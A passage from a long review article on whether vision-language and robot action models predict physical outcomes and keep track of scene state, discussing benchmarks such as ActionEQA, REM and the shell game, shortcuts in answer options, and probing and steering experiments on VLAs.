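Gemini 1.5's gain of 4.02 points on slides therefore means it scored about 13 points higher on the kept items than on the excluded ones. Identifying the moving object was associated with better prediction of slides and drops. But even if the model had done as well on the excluded items as on the kept ones, its overall score would have risen by only 4 points, and people were ahead by far more than that.

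Failing to notice or identify the moving object was therefore not the main problem. Gao and colleagues also conclude that the models lack the physical knowledge to simulate how objects interact. Their filter can't establish that, because its questions covered a ball's colour and shape but not its position, direction and speed, which determine what it will hit.

The perception results suggest that the models get properties such as speed wrong. In ManiSkill scenes, the same models scored between 23% and 37% when asked which of two objects was faster, where guessing would score 33%. They scored between 43% and 59% in another simulator, ThreeDWorld, where people scored 90%. A model that can't identify the faster ball may predict the wrong collision even if it has learned how balls bounce.

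A stricter control would keep only items on which the model had also given the positions and speeds correctly. Another would supply those values in words and ask for the outcome. If the model still failed, poor perception would no longer be a good explanation. If it succeeded when given the values in words, it could predict the outcome but had been unable to get the inputs from the pictures. Either problem would lead a robot to the same mistake, but the first calls for better training on physical effects and the second for better spatial perception.

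### Colours that change the answer

Gao and colleagues changed one attribute of a scene at a time to test whether the models' judgements depended on colour, which does not affect outcomes such as whether a mug falls. Models tended to judge blue objects as faster than green ones, for example. Colour also affected counting, and shape affected several tasks. Size and position had smaller effects.

They measure the effect of an attribute by the average deviation of a model's accuracy from its mean:

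(1/N) Σ |p̄ − pᵢ| / p̄

Here pᵢ is accuracy under the i-th of N variations, such as different colours, and p̄ is the average accuracy. If a model counted red objects with 60% accuracy, green with 50% and blue with 40%, the deviations would be 20%, 0% and 20% of the mean, giving a score of about 13%. Scores for the effect of colour on counting ranged from 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 17% for Qwen2.5-VL.

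The measure ignores the direction of each deviation, so random variation alone will keep it above zero. Colour can also affect visibility, and a grey cube on a grey table is harder for anyone to count. The bias towards blue objects is harder to explain by visibility, which gives no reason for a model to answer blue rather than green. These tests covered only perception, but an error in judging speed would carry over into any prediction that used that judgement.

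The models did respond to the scene. Their accuracy rose when two objects differed more in size, speed or duration, which would not happen if they answered from the question alone. They seem to detect large physical differences but not small ones.

### From an instruction to seven numbers

WM-ABench describes actions in short phrases, but a controller for a robot arm needs numbers. Bao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ActionEQA*, tested whether VLMs can connect the two. They took pairs of frames from three collections of real robot recordings and described what the robot had done between them at three levels. The highest level is the goal, such as "Put the lemon on the plate". The middle level describes the movement of the robot's gripper in words, for instance a tilt of 23.6 degrees clockwise around the X-axis. The lowest level is a list of seven numbers:

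a = [Δx, Δy, Δz, Δroll, Δpitch, Δyaw, Δgripper]

Each action is described by seven numbers. The first three are the change in the gripper's position, the next three are its rotation, and the last is how far it opened or closed. In a forward question, the model gets the first image and the action and chooses the resulting image from four. In an inverse question, it gets both images and chooses the action from four. There are 8,795 questions in all.

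Among 34 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 58.4% overall. People scored 95.6%. The following table averages the results over the recording collections that Bao and colleagues used at each level:

| How the question describes the action | Gemini 2.5 Pro forward | Gemini 2.5 Pro inverse | People forward | People inverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 65.7% | 75.1% | 97.2% | 96.1% |
| Movement in words | 43.4% | 43.5% | 94.5% | 95.5% |
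| Seven numbers | 50.4% | 72.6% | 97.0% | 93.2% |

Bao and colleagues conclude that models do worst when movements are described in words, even worse than when they are given as raw numbers. This suggests that models have trouble relating the language of motion to three-dimensional space. They also conclude that models are better at inferring an action than at predicting its result, by 4.3 points on average across the 34 models. ENACT found the same pattern in most of the stronger models.

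The answer options make both conclusions less secure. Bao and colleagues made the wrong lists of numbers from the right one by reversing signs, replacing the largest movement with zero, or moving values to the wrong positions. In one printed example, a wrong option changes the gripper's opening by 20.435, although that value is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, so a reader can rule it out without any image. Another option has exactly 0.0 where the right answer has a rotation of 20.435 degrees, and a round zero looks suspicious among measurements given to three decimal places. Discarding both leaves two options, so a guess has a 50% chance of being right.

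The scores are consistent with models using such clues. Claude Opus 4 scored 71.9% on the inverse number questions from one collection, DROID, but only 27.8% on forward questions about simple goals from the same recordings. For six models that Bao and colleagues examined more closely on DROID, numbers were easier than words only when the numbers were the answer options. When the models had to choose an image, they averaged 34.0% with movements in words and 34.8% with numbers. When they had to choose the action, they averaged 31.6% for words and 48.6% for numbers.

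Some of the difference may still be real. On the forward questions from another collection, BridgeData V2, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 51.8% with numbers and 42.2% with words, and clues in a list of options could not have helped it there. A blind baseline for the inverse questions would show how much the options reveal about the answers, as would fitting a text model to the questions, which Brown and colleagues recommend.

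### Cameras on the arm and across the room

Bao and colleagues' ablations changed the camera view instead of removing the images. Using the same six models and DROID, they compared a camera on the robot's wrist with one across the room. The wrist camera raised the average score from 56.5% to 80.3% on inverse goal questions and from 43.2% to 55.4% on forward goal questions. Models that answered from a language prior would not have gained from a better view, so these models must have used the images for goal questions.

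On the inverse number questions, the wrist camera raised the average score by only 3 points, from 48.6% to 51.6%. The gain may be small because much of the score came from the answer options, or because neither camera showed small movements well.

Adding camera views did not reliably improve scores. The six models averaged 48.6% on forward goal questions when given both images side by side, less than with the wrist camera alone. On BridgeData V2, using four outside cameras instead of one lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 47.3% to 42.1% but raised InternVL3-14B's from 44.6% to 49.8%. Engineers who add cameras to a robot can't assume that the VLM will combine the views.

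### Following the gripper and predicting what it does

Even a perfect forward score on ActionEQA would mean different things at the three levels. "Put the lemon on the plate" states the outcome, so the model only has to find the picture with the lemon on the plate. ENACT's action lists have the same weakness. The numeric actions in ActionEQA give the gripper's change of position and rotation but not what happens to any object, so a model could often find the right picture by locating the gripper, without predicting what happens to the things it touches.

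In one error, Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the gripper but missed the effect of the action. The robot closed its gripper on a pan and then moved, so the pan moved too. The model rejected the correct picture because the instruction had not mentioned moving the pan.

Other errors had more to do with the benchmark's conventions than with physics. Directions are relative to the robot's base, so "left" for the robot can be "right" in the picture. The prompt also defined clockwise by looking outwards along each axis, and in one case the model used the more common convention of looking back towards the origin. People followed these rules and scored about 95%. Failing to apply them is a real problem for a model that has to control an arm, but such a model might still correctly predict what an action would do to a mug.

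Accuracy also depended on the length of the movement. On forward questions with numbers, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 38.6% on the shortest quarter of movements (under about 9 centimetres) and 56.5% on the longest quarter (about 17 to 42 centimetres). For rotations, accuracy instead fell from 52.5% on the smallest quarter to 37.1% on the largest. Bao and colleagues suggest that long movements are easier to see, while large rotations hide parts of the scene and change its appearance. Long movements may also make the four pictures less alike, so that the right one is easier to pick even if the model predicts no better. Under either explanation, a robot choosing between a 5-centimetre and a 20-centimetre push needs accurate predictions for short movements.

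Bao and colleagues also sorted a sample of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors by cause. They attributed 59% of the errors on goals to perception, compared with 44% of those on numbers, where faulty reasoning about space and physics was more common. They identified causes partly by reading the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect how it reached its answer. Still, the result agrees with Gao and colleagues' analysis on one point, that correcting what a model perceives would fix some of its wrong predictions but leave many others.

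### What newer models might do

Neither benchmark's published results cover a model released in 2026. The newest models that Gao and colleagues tested date from the first half of 2025, and the newest of the 34 that Bao and colleagues tested, Qwen3-VL-8B, dates from October of that year. The best scores on single moves and slides rose quickly between the two groups of models that Gao and colleagues tested, so the models of late 2026 may well do much better on those tasks. The best pushing score also rose, from 33.5% to 50%, but was still only half the human score. In the closest newer evidence, from Causal Plan, GPT-5.6-sol did better than guessing but got most of the multiple-choice questions wrong. Those questions differ too much from WM-ABench's to show whether pushing is still hard for models.

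## Keeping track of a scene over many frames

A robot arm puts a mug in a cardboard box, closes the lid and carries the box to the garage. Predicting what will happen if the arm turns the box upside down requires the information that the mug is inside, which the current image doesn't show. To predict the effects of a series of actions, a model therefore has to keep an estimate of the scene's state and update it at every step.

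Many EQA questions don't test whether a model can keep track of a scene over many frames. For example, OpenEQA (Majumdar et al.) includes the question "What is below the white plastic storage bin?" A model can answer it from a single frame that shows the bin.

Even a question that takes several frames to answer may not test whether a model keeps track of a scene. In VSI-Super-Recall, a benchmark from *Cambrian-S* (2025), annotators edited an unusual object into four frames of a longer video. *Solving Spatial Supersensing Without Spatial Supersensing* (2025) then solved the benchmark almost perfectly using a program with no long-term memory. The program finds the few frames showing the object by matching images to text.

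*Cambrian-S* also compares one model's scores when it is given one frame and when it is given 32. On EgoSchema, a set of questions about first-person videos where random guessing would score 20%, the model scored 44.0% and 48.1%. Either the questions seldom need more than one frame, or this model made little use of the extra frames.

### REM: more objects, more copies, more frames

*REM* (Thompson, Garcia-Lopez and Bisk, 2025) simulates a camera moving among coloured cuboids, spheres and cones, so that the difficulty can be varied in a controlled way. The model gets 2 to 64 images and is told how the camera moved from each one to the next, such as one metre forward or 15 degrees right. Scenes hold 8 to 48 objects, and the number of identical copies also varies. The shapes are plain so that recognising them should be easy. The main set has 47,019 questions about 3,119 routes.

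People answered a sample of 154 questions, with unlimited time and a scratchpad:

| Question type | Chance | People | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which kind of object is more numerous | 33.3% | 96.3% | 64.1% | 74.0% |
| Which object is further left | 50.0% | 99.3% | 100.0% | 78.9% |
| Which object appeared first | 33.3% | 98.2% | 83.8% | 94.6% |
| How many there are | – | 97.5% | 72.5% | 70.0% |
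| How many, when there are at least two | – | 97.7% | 59.1% | 54.5% |

The sample has only about 40 questions of each type, so one answer changes a type's score by about 2.5 points. On the full set, o3 scored 80.0% overall. That figure gives the four types equal weight, even though left/right questions, on which o3 scored highest, make up only 3% of the set. Counting every question equally gives 76%.

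o3's accuracy on comparisons and left/right questions fell steeply as it saw more objects, but only moderately as routes got longer. Longer routes didn't make it worse at judging which object appeared first, and they had no consistent effect on how much it undercounted.

Poor memory did not cause all the counting errors. As a control, Thompson and colleagues asked o3 to count objects in single images. When there were at least two objects, its answers averaged 65% of the true number, compared with 73% on routes with several images. They take the higher figure as a sign that o3 added up some objects across frames. But its answers on the longer routes also stayed close to the largest number visible in any one frame, so it may have counted only the objects in one crowded frame.

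Another set of routes makes this shortcut fail. The camera turns in a full circle, 15 degrees at a time. Halfway round, it faces a second group of objects in the same arrangement as the first. Most of the objects are different, but one or two match objects in the first group, so both groups might contain a red sphere, for example. The model gets a text description of every turn, which is enough to work out that the two spheres are in different places.

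o3 was correct more than 90% of the time when the right answer was one, but when the right answer was two, it gave a lower number in 86% of cases with one copied object and 90% of cases with two copied objects. It may have mistaken the two spheres for the same one, or reported the largest number of spheres it had seen in a single frame. Either would produce the answer "one" without using a map of where the spheres are.

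### Selection, clustering and propagation

In August 2026, Thompson took up the question of what EQA benchmarks require in his master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon, *Evaluating World Models in Embodied Question Answering* (2026). The thesis sorts questions by the weakest procedure that is enough to answer them. In the table, the first example is the OpenEQA question, and the other two illustrate the definitions:

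| Procedure | What the model has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Find one relevant observation, oₖ | "What is below the white plastic storage bin?", when one frame shows the bin |
| Clustering | Combine neighbouring observations, oᵢ to oⱼ, into one place | "How many chairs are in the dining room?", when no frame shows the whole room |
| Propagation | Carry a state estimate, ŝₜ, through the whole episode | "Where is the mug?", after the robot has boxed it and moved the box |

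The procedures are nested, so a model that can propagate state can also answer the easier questions. A designer has to classify each question together with its recording, because the same wording can require different procedures. For example, "Where is the mug?" needs only selection if the mug never left the table.

Propagation corresponds to the function g, which updates the state estimate, and not to f, which predicts what an action would do.

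Thompson finds that the prominent EQA benchmarks mostly test selection from a single frame. His benchmark, Campus-Bench, has selection and propagation questions about three recordings, each of which covers a campus and lasts several hours. According to the thesis's abstract, a leading model that accepts very long inputs did well on selection but very poorly on propagation.

He then had the same model work through the recordings piece by piece, building a hierarchical record of places and their contents, and search that record for the answer. The model then did much better on propagation and remained competitive on selection. He concludes that such models struggle to maintain state internally. The improvement also shows that the model could recognise enough of what it saw, and reason well enough about a written state, to answer many of the questions it had previously got wrong.

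### Is the problem state or long input?

On Campus-Bench, the model did well on one type of question and badly on the other, even though both types came with the same recordings. Language models often have trouble with very long inputs on any subject, but length alone can't explain this difference.

Length could still matter indirectly, because propagation questions may depend on many observations. Suppose a model finds each observation in a long recording 95% of the time. It will answer 95% of questions that need one observation, but only 36% of those that need twenty (0.95²⁰), even if it always updates the state correctly. The written record could then have helped by letting the model search the recording a little at a time. It also gave the model more computation. A better test would use a short input that still requires propagation.

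The shell game is one. A ball goes under one of three identical cups, someone swaps the cups, and the model has to say where the ball is. No single frame shows the answer. Liu and Lee (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, built a benchmark of such videos and found the best models near chance. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game*, tested newer models, using that benchmark, a similar one made of still images, and longer games. Chance is 33.3% throughout:

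| Model | Cups, 5 swaps | Shells, 10 swaps | Cups, 16 swaps | Shells, 50 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, answering directly | 30% | 34% | 32% | 35% |
| GPT-6 Sol, reasoning first | 84% | 99% | 78% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, reasoning first | 96% | 97.6% | 34% | 40% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, trained on the game, answering directly | 100% | 91.6% | 37% | 38% |
| The same with recurrence added | 100% | 99.6% | 91% | 99% |

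The ten-swap game shows each swap as one image. GPT-6 Sol did no better than guessing when it answered directly, so a model can fail at propagation even without a long input. When the model could write out its reasoning first, it got nearly every game right. The same pattern appeared on Campus-Bench.

Liu and Lee offer a theoretical reason. Each swap's result depends on the one before, but a model with a fixed number of layers can carry out only a limited number of dependent steps before it produces a word. Each word it writes becomes input for another pass through the layers, so a model that writes down the ball's position can continue from there. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* proves that the tracking problem is NC¹-complete, which suggests that models of fixed depth can't solve it for arbitrarily long sequences of swaps without writing intermediate steps.

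Liu and Lee also report that models answering directly couldn't learn the game even with enough training. Ye and colleagues did train one to solve five-swap games, perhaps because they made it name the ball's position after every group of frames during training. But it didn't learn a general rule, and its accuracy on long games was close to chance. They then changed the model so that each attention layer, the part that draws on earlier input, could also use its own earlier results. Trained on the same examples, which had at most 30 swaps, this version scored 99% on 50-swap games. The original model evidently failed on long games because it had no way to carry the state forward, not because it had too few examples.

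On the Perception Test, a general set of questions about ordinary videos, the recurrent version scored 1.8 points lower overall than the non-recurrent one after the same fine-tuning. It scored 3.0 to 5.8 points higher on several types of question about the state after an action, but 7.7 points lower on the order of events. A model that keeps overwriting its state with the latest version is less able to pick out an earlier moment.

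Long inputs do cause errors of their own. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 96% on five cup swaps. If it had kept making independent mistakes at that rate, it would have scored about 88% on sixteen, but it scored 34%. GPT-6 Sol scored 97% on fifty shell swaps, so not all current models have this limit. The shell game is also harder than tracking objects in most homes, where a model that loses track of a mug can often recognise it when it reappears.

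### When a written state doesn't help

Writing the state down helps only if what the model writes is accurate. In *Theory of Space*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) showed models the same simulated rooms either as images or as text giving each object's rough direction and distance. A script chose the route, so the models didn't have to explore. With the script designed for the images, GPT-5.2 answered 57.1% of spatial questions correctly from images and 83.9% from text. Gemini 3 Pro scored 60.5% and 86.7%.

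Both models scored about 95% when Zhang and colleagues gave them a correct map of the rooms. When the models had to write their own map before answering, they did slightly worse than with no map. A record did help Thompson's model on Campus-Bench, but that model built its record as it went and could rely on it later. In Zhang's test, the models wrote the map after the tour, too late to prevent any mistakes in their memory of it.

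Zhang and colleagues also asked the models to update a map after every step, but this didn't guarantee a good final map either. GPT-5.2's positional accuracy was 72.4% for objects that had just come into view, but 42.0% for the final map of all the rooms. Part of that drop may come from converting each view into a shared set of coordinates. The models also often failed to maintain state, replacing a correct position with a wrong one later in the tour.

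The models also sometimes failed to update their record of a scene after it changed. After the first tour, Zhang and colleagues secretly moved or turned four objects and let the models look again. When an object had been turned, GPT-5.2 repeated its earlier answer about which way it faced in 68.9% of cases with images and 5.5% with text. Zhang and colleagues call this belief inertia. Poor visual perception may partly explain it, because GPT-5.2 was bad at judging which way objects faced even on first sight, and a model that gives the same default answer each time would also seem not to update.

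Weak perception is a bigger problem in *SpaMEM* (Liao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), though its results at first seem to support Thompson strongly. Objects appear, move and disappear in simulated houses, and the model has to list what is there, given either a correct written history or only the images. The score, F₁, runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing and invented objects. InternVL3 scored 0.90 with the written history and 0.13 with only the images, and Qwen3-VL scored 0.91 and 0.17.

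Liao and colleagues conclude that the models depend on text to keep track of a scene. But Qwen3-VL scored only 0.10 when listing the objects in a single view, which requires no memory of earlier images, so its low score on the image sequences may have nothing to do with memory. InternVL3 scored 0.36 on single views, which makes a memory failure more plausible for that model. Even with the full history in text, no model scored above 0.20 out of 1 when asked to trace an object's path from one container to another.

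Some developers now add written or mapped memory to improve performance. *LSM-VLM*, for example, gives Qwen3-VL-8B a local map and a list of objects and their relations, and reaches 69.2% on VSI-Bench. It also adds object detectors, generated views of unseen areas and further training, so the score doesn't show how much the memory contributed.

The choice of what to store matters too. *Beyond Episodic Evaluation* (2026) had agents answer a series of questions in the same building while keeping their memory from one question to the next. Floor maps recorded where the agent could go but not what it had seen there. A robot with only a floor map could find its way back to the garage without knowing that the mug was in the box. In the same study, agents trained on short histories did poorly on long ones.

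## Evidence from inside the models

When a VLM answers that a blue strawberry is red, researchers can measure and change the model's intermediate values to check whether it detected the blue.

### How probes and interventions work

A VLM processes its input through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every piece of the image and text. Researchers can train a small model, called a probe, to predict one fact from those activations.

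Suppose the fact is the distance from a mug to the edge of a table. The researcher runs the VLM on many images for which the distance is known and records the activations h at one layer. She then fits weights w and a constant b so that the estimate ŷ = w·h + b comes close to the true distance y, and tests the probe on new images. The usual score is:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here ȳ is the average distance. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that does no better than always predicting the average gets a score of 0. For yes/no facts, the probe is a classifier and the score is its accuracy.

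A high score shows that the activations contain information about the distance, but a low score doesn't prove that the information is missing, because a probe this simple can read only what the model stores in a simple form. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* reports that such probes work much better on π0.5, a widely studied VLA, than on the older OpenVLA.

To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to intervene by changing the activations while the model runs and checking whether its output changes. They can erase the part of the activations that the probe reads, steer the model by adding a fixed vector to its activations, or copy in activations from another run, which is called activation patching. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, ran VLAs on an original instruction and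 on an altered one, for example with "left" changed to "right". They then repeated the altered run with one layer's activations copied from the original run. If that brings the output back towards the original, the layer carries information that affects the output.

Almost any large disturbance will change what a model does, so an intervention needs a control, usually a random change of the same size.

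### Remembered colours and pictured colours

Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *Pixels Versus Priors*, used both methods to study conflicts between images and remembered facts. They recoloured 575 familiar objects and made 877 pictures that reversed the usual sizes of two things, such as a fly larger than a strawberry. They asked three VLMs either about the object in the picture ("What color is this strawberry?") or about the usual case ("What color are most strawberries?"). With recoloured objects, the models correctly answered 82 to 84% of the questions about the picture but only 38 to 47% of those about the usual case, because they often gave the colour in the picture.

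To follow an answer as it formed, they applied the model's final output step to the activations at each layer, as if the model had to answer at that point. When they asked LLaVA-Next about the colour of "most strawberries", the remembered colour gained probability in the middle and later layers, and the pictured colour overtook it near the end. When they asked about the colour of "this strawberry", the pictured colour was ahead by the middle layers.

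Golovanevsky and colleagues conclude that models start from memory and shift to the image later. Their counts support this better for LLaVA-Next than for Qwen2-VL or Janus-Pro. On the "most" questions about colour, the lead changed at least once in 58% of cases for LLaVA-Next, 25% for Qwen2-VL and 11% for Janus-Pro. In Janus-Pro, changes towards the remembered colour were more common than changes away from it.

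The steering results are stronger. For each recoloured object, the researchers subtracted the activations for the "most" question from those for the "this" question, and averaged the differences over the dataset. Adding the resulting vector pushed a model towards the picture, and subtracting it pushed the model towards memory. The table shows how many of a model's initially wrong answers each push corrected, and the layers where it worked best:

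| Model | Colour, towards picture | Colour, towards memory | Size, towards picture | Size, towards memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next | 89.9% (16–19) | 57.2% (11–18) | 66.9% (10–18) | 27.6% (14–23) |
| Qwen2-VL | 93.6% (18–21) | 56.8% (17–22) | 85.5% (17–24) | 52.4% (11–22) |
| Janus-Pro | 94.0% (17–20) | 46.3% (16–19) | 71.4% (15–18) | 45.2% (17–21) |

The colour results are good evidence that the models had detected the colours they failed to report. The same vector was used in every case, so the information that one object was blue and another purple must have come from the model's own processing of the image. This is stronger evidence than the repeated sampling in *Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes*.

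How the vector works is less clear. Because it is the difference between two questions, it may make the model answer the "this" question instead of the "most" question, without changing how much the model relies on visual evidence. Golovanevsky and colleagues also tested the vector on the same dataset they used to build it. A blue strawberry on a white background is easy to see, so the result may not hold for a chair with a missing leg.

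### The layers where the image takes effect

*Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding* (Long, Oh and colleagues, 2025) compares models' activations on the same questions with and without the image. At each layer, it measures the cosine distance between the two sets of activations at the last token before the answer. It also sorts the questions by whether removing the image changed the answer.

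In the early layers, the distance was about the same for both groups. From some layer onwards, it grew faster for the questions whose answers changed. The shift came around layers 18–20 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 20–22 in Gemma-3-4B, and about 60% of the way through the layers in three sizes of Gemma 3. Long and colleagues chose the exact layers by hand, but they found a shift in all ten models they tested, on all six datasets.

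The shift is partly a result of how the examples were sorted. If removing the image changes the answer, the activations must differ by the final layer, so the two groups had to separate somewhere. Where they separate is more informative, because it was similar across datasets and roughly matches the layers where steering changed colour answers in other models. Earlier layers may still process the image at other positions before it affects the last piece of text.

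To measure how much the image influenced each answer, Long and colleagues then averaged the distance over the layers after the shift. On a benchmark built to expose language priors, this average had a rank correlation of 0.72 with whether Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered correctly, while the amount of attention the model gave to the image had a correlation of only 0.09. Attention to the image is therefore weak evidence that this model used what the image showed. For InternVL3-8B, the correlation with attention was higher, at 0.50.

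But the distance that activations move is a poor guide to how much the output depends on them. When Long and colleagues increased Qwen2.5-VL-7B's attention to images, the average distance rose from 0.038 to 0.144, but accuracy rose only from 50.0% to 52.3%. Wulff and Cangelosi studied a VLA called GR00T N1.7 and found that swapping direction words such as "left" and "right" had some of the largest effects on its actions but changed its activations overall comparatively little.

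### Looking for the next state in robot models

Questions about colour and size require no prediction. A VLA that acts on objects is a more natural place to look for one, and Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, did so. An earlier study, *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025), had trained probes on OpenVLA for current facts, such as whether the robot is holding a bowl. Molinari and colleagues considered it trivial to find the current scene inside a model that receives it as input, so they probed for the change instead:

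Δe = eₜ₊ₖ − eₜ

Here eₜ is the average of the image encoder's output at step t, and K is the number of steps ahead. Molinari and colleagues used 400 episodes from LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, and trained linear probes and small neural networks on activations from four layers. The best probes scored an R² of 0.09 to 0.18 one step ahead and 0.52 to 0.67 thirty steps ahead, depending on the group of tasks. The researchers think scores improve with K because the change in a single step is small compared with the noise.

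Molinari and colleagues ran two controls. The first shuffled the labels, and all 123 probes with a positive R² beat their shuffled versions. The second trained probes on the image encoder's output alone, to check whether a probe could learn how scenes change without OpenVLA's activations. The best probes that used those activations beat these baselines for every group of tasks and every K. The researchers take this as evidence of an internal world model.

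A simpler explanation is that OpenVLA's activations also contain information about the instruction and the movement the model is about to make, which the encoder's output lacks. A probe that can detect that the arm is about to move left can predict much of how the picture will change, even if OpenVLA has predicted nothing. A fairer baseline would receive the image, the instruction and the chosen action. Also, in 12 of the 16 combinations of task group and K, the best probe received the encoder's output as well as the activations, so its score doesn't measure the activations alone.

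Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing the effects of actions in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*. They used OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, on one task with two mugs and two plates. From each of 404 simulated states, they ran 32 different action sequences and recorded how far the mugs moved. All 32 sequences had the same starting scene and instruction, so neither was enough to predict which outcome would follow.

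Their probes received a compressed version of the activations, z, and a summary of the candidate actions, u. They compared two forms:

Additive: change = a·z + b·u

Bilinear: change = zᵀMu

An action's effect depends on the state, so raising the gripper lifts a mug only if the gripper is holding it. The bilinear probe can represent this dependence, whereas the additive probe gives an action the same effect in every state. On new episodes, the bilinear probe scored an R² of 0.90 to 0.98 for the mugs' movements, compared with 0.80 to 0.95 for the additive probe. A probe that did not use the action scored 0.64 for the white mug's final height, and adding the bilinear part raised this to 0.95.

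Jeong and colleagues conclude that the activations encode what an action will do to the objects. Their results could also mean that OpenVLA-OFT provides only the state estimate ŝ and the probe predicts the outcome. The probe was given the actions and trained on their simulated outcomes, so it could have learned the transition function f itself and needed only the positions of the gripper and the mugs from the activations. Comparing the two probes can't distinguish these explanations, because both used the same activations.

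### Information that goes unused

A model can also hold information that has little effect on what it does. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) trained probes to identify the kind of prompt a VLA had received, such as normal, empty or negated. The probes were right more than 99% of the time. Yet when π0.5 was told not to do a task, it did it anyway in 29 of 30 trials.

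Jeong and colleagues found the same gap when they tried to steer OpenVLA-OFT to bring the white mug closer to its plate. A probe could read the current distance between the two from the model's activations, but steering along the probe's direction increased that distance by about 11 millimetres. Steering reduced the distance, by about 12 millimetres, only when they also calculated how the model's action module would respond to the change in activations.

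Grant and colleagues used patching to find out what the last layers of a VLA represent. They recorded activations from the final two of the 18 layers in π0.5's action module while a real robot arm did one task. They then copied those activations into the model while the arm was supposed to do another task. The arm did the recorded task in 44 of 52 trials, compared with none of 49 trials without the copied activations and one of 48 with random changes of the same size. When the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres and used the copied activations, the arm went to the object's old position in all 50 trials, sometimes closing its gripper on nothing.

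These layers evidently encode a movement to a particular place, not to the object that used to be there. Grant and colleagues argue that this explains why VLAs fail when someone moves an object slightly. But they replaced the activations in the last two layers at every step, which left the current image little chance to affect the movement. When they didn't replace the activations, the arm went to the object's new position, so π0.5 had used the scene to determine where to reach.

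### Testing whether a prediction affects the action

A causal test of forward prediction would have to change only what the model predicts. Suppose a model controlling a robot plans to push a mug 20 centimetres, and a researcher has found activations that represent where the mug will end up. She would change them from "on the table" to "on the floor" without changing how the model represents the mug's current position or the planned push. If the model uses the prediction, the robot should choose a shorter push.

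In a VLM, the change should affect the answers to several questions, such as whether the mug will still be within reach. If the only difference is that the model now outputs "falls", the researcher may have changed the word and not the prediction. A change in the robot's movement isn't enough to show that a prediction changed either. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) steered OpenVLA and another VLA along directions for properties such as speed. This altered how they moved, but it need not involve any prediction of an outcome.

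*Making Future-Predictive Representations Actionable* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports part of such a test on Fast-WAM, a robot model built on a video generator instead of a VLM. Fast-WAM learns to predict future images during training but produces only actions when it controls a robot. A probe on its later layers predicted the main component of the coming change in the scene with an R² of 0.89.

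They first used regression to remove the part of that change that the robot's action and position could explain, which deals with the main weakness of the OpenVLA study. They then erased the rest from the activations that the action module reads, four layers at a time. In the table, a value of 1 means that the actions shifted as much as they do when the model starts from different random noise:

| Layers | Shift after erasing future information | Shift after random erasure |
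|---|---|---|
| 8–11 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| 14–17 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| 18–21 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 22–25 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| 26–29 | 1.06 | 0.90 |

Wang and colleagues call the two columns nearly indistinguishable and conclude that the model does not use most of this information. This slightly understates the difference. Erasing future information had a larger effect than random erasure in every row, and the effect was about three quarters larger in layers 18–21. But in those layers it raised the error in the actions by 11%, compared with 9% for random erasure, so the information seems to have done little to make the actions more accurate. The same erasure shifted the actions much more when the researchers added a pathway that carries information from the video layers to the action module, which shows that the test can detect information a model uses.

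The erased information described what would happen next in a recorded demonstration, not what each of several possible actions would do. Jeong and colleagues varied the actions, but their steering changed the robot's movement without isolating a prediction inside the model. A researcher could combine the two designs by running many actions from the same state, finding activations that track their different outcomes, and erasing only those. If a VLA chooses actions by predicting their effects, this erasure should make it worse at telling a safe push from one that knocks the mug off the table.

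## What agents rely on when they act

Unlike a model that answers a single question, an agent acts many times, and each mistake changes the situation it faces next. If a robot gets each of 15 steps right 90% of the time and any failure ruins the task, it finishes about 21% of its tasks (0.9¹⁵). But an agent can also observe the results of its actions. If the robot notices each failed step and can retry it once, each step succeeds 99% of the time and it finishes about 86% of its tasks (0.99¹⁵).

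Retrying works only when the robot detects the failure and can undo it. A robot can try again after failing to grasp a mug, but not after knocking it off the table and breaking it. When mistakes can be undone, an agent can succeed by correcting them even if its predictions are poor, so a high success rate doesn't show that it predicted the effects of its actions.

### Planner, judge and controller

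As a high-level planner, a VLM chooses steps such as "open the fridge" and leaves other software to carry them out. *VagueBench* (2026) describes the loop in two parts. With I for the instruction, oₜ for the current observation, hₜ for the history and zₜ for the plan:

zₜ = planner(I, oₜ, hₜ)

(oₜ₊₁, hₜ₊₁) = environment(zₜ, oₜ, hₜ)

The environment supplies the next observation, so a planner never has to predict it. The planner could work by choosing a plausible step, observing the result and choosing again.

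A VLM can also judge whether a step or a whole task has succeeded. Developers use these judgments to choose the next step or to reward a robot during training. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) tested this use of a VLM on four simulated tasks. Without the VLM's judgment, the remaining reward could favour arm movements that looked like an expert's but never completed the task. Showing the VLM only the last frame of each attempt also gave weaker results than selecting a more informative frame.

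A language prior is a particular risk for a model that judges whether an action worked, because commands usually succeed in written accounts of housework. The planner prompt in *Advancing Omnimodal Embodied Agents from Isolated Skills to Everyday Physical Autonomy* (2026) guards against this by telling the model to treat past commands as attempts, and to trust images from before and after an action over the command's intended effect.

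The third role is as the backbone of a VLA, which outputs the movements themselves.

### Household planning without images

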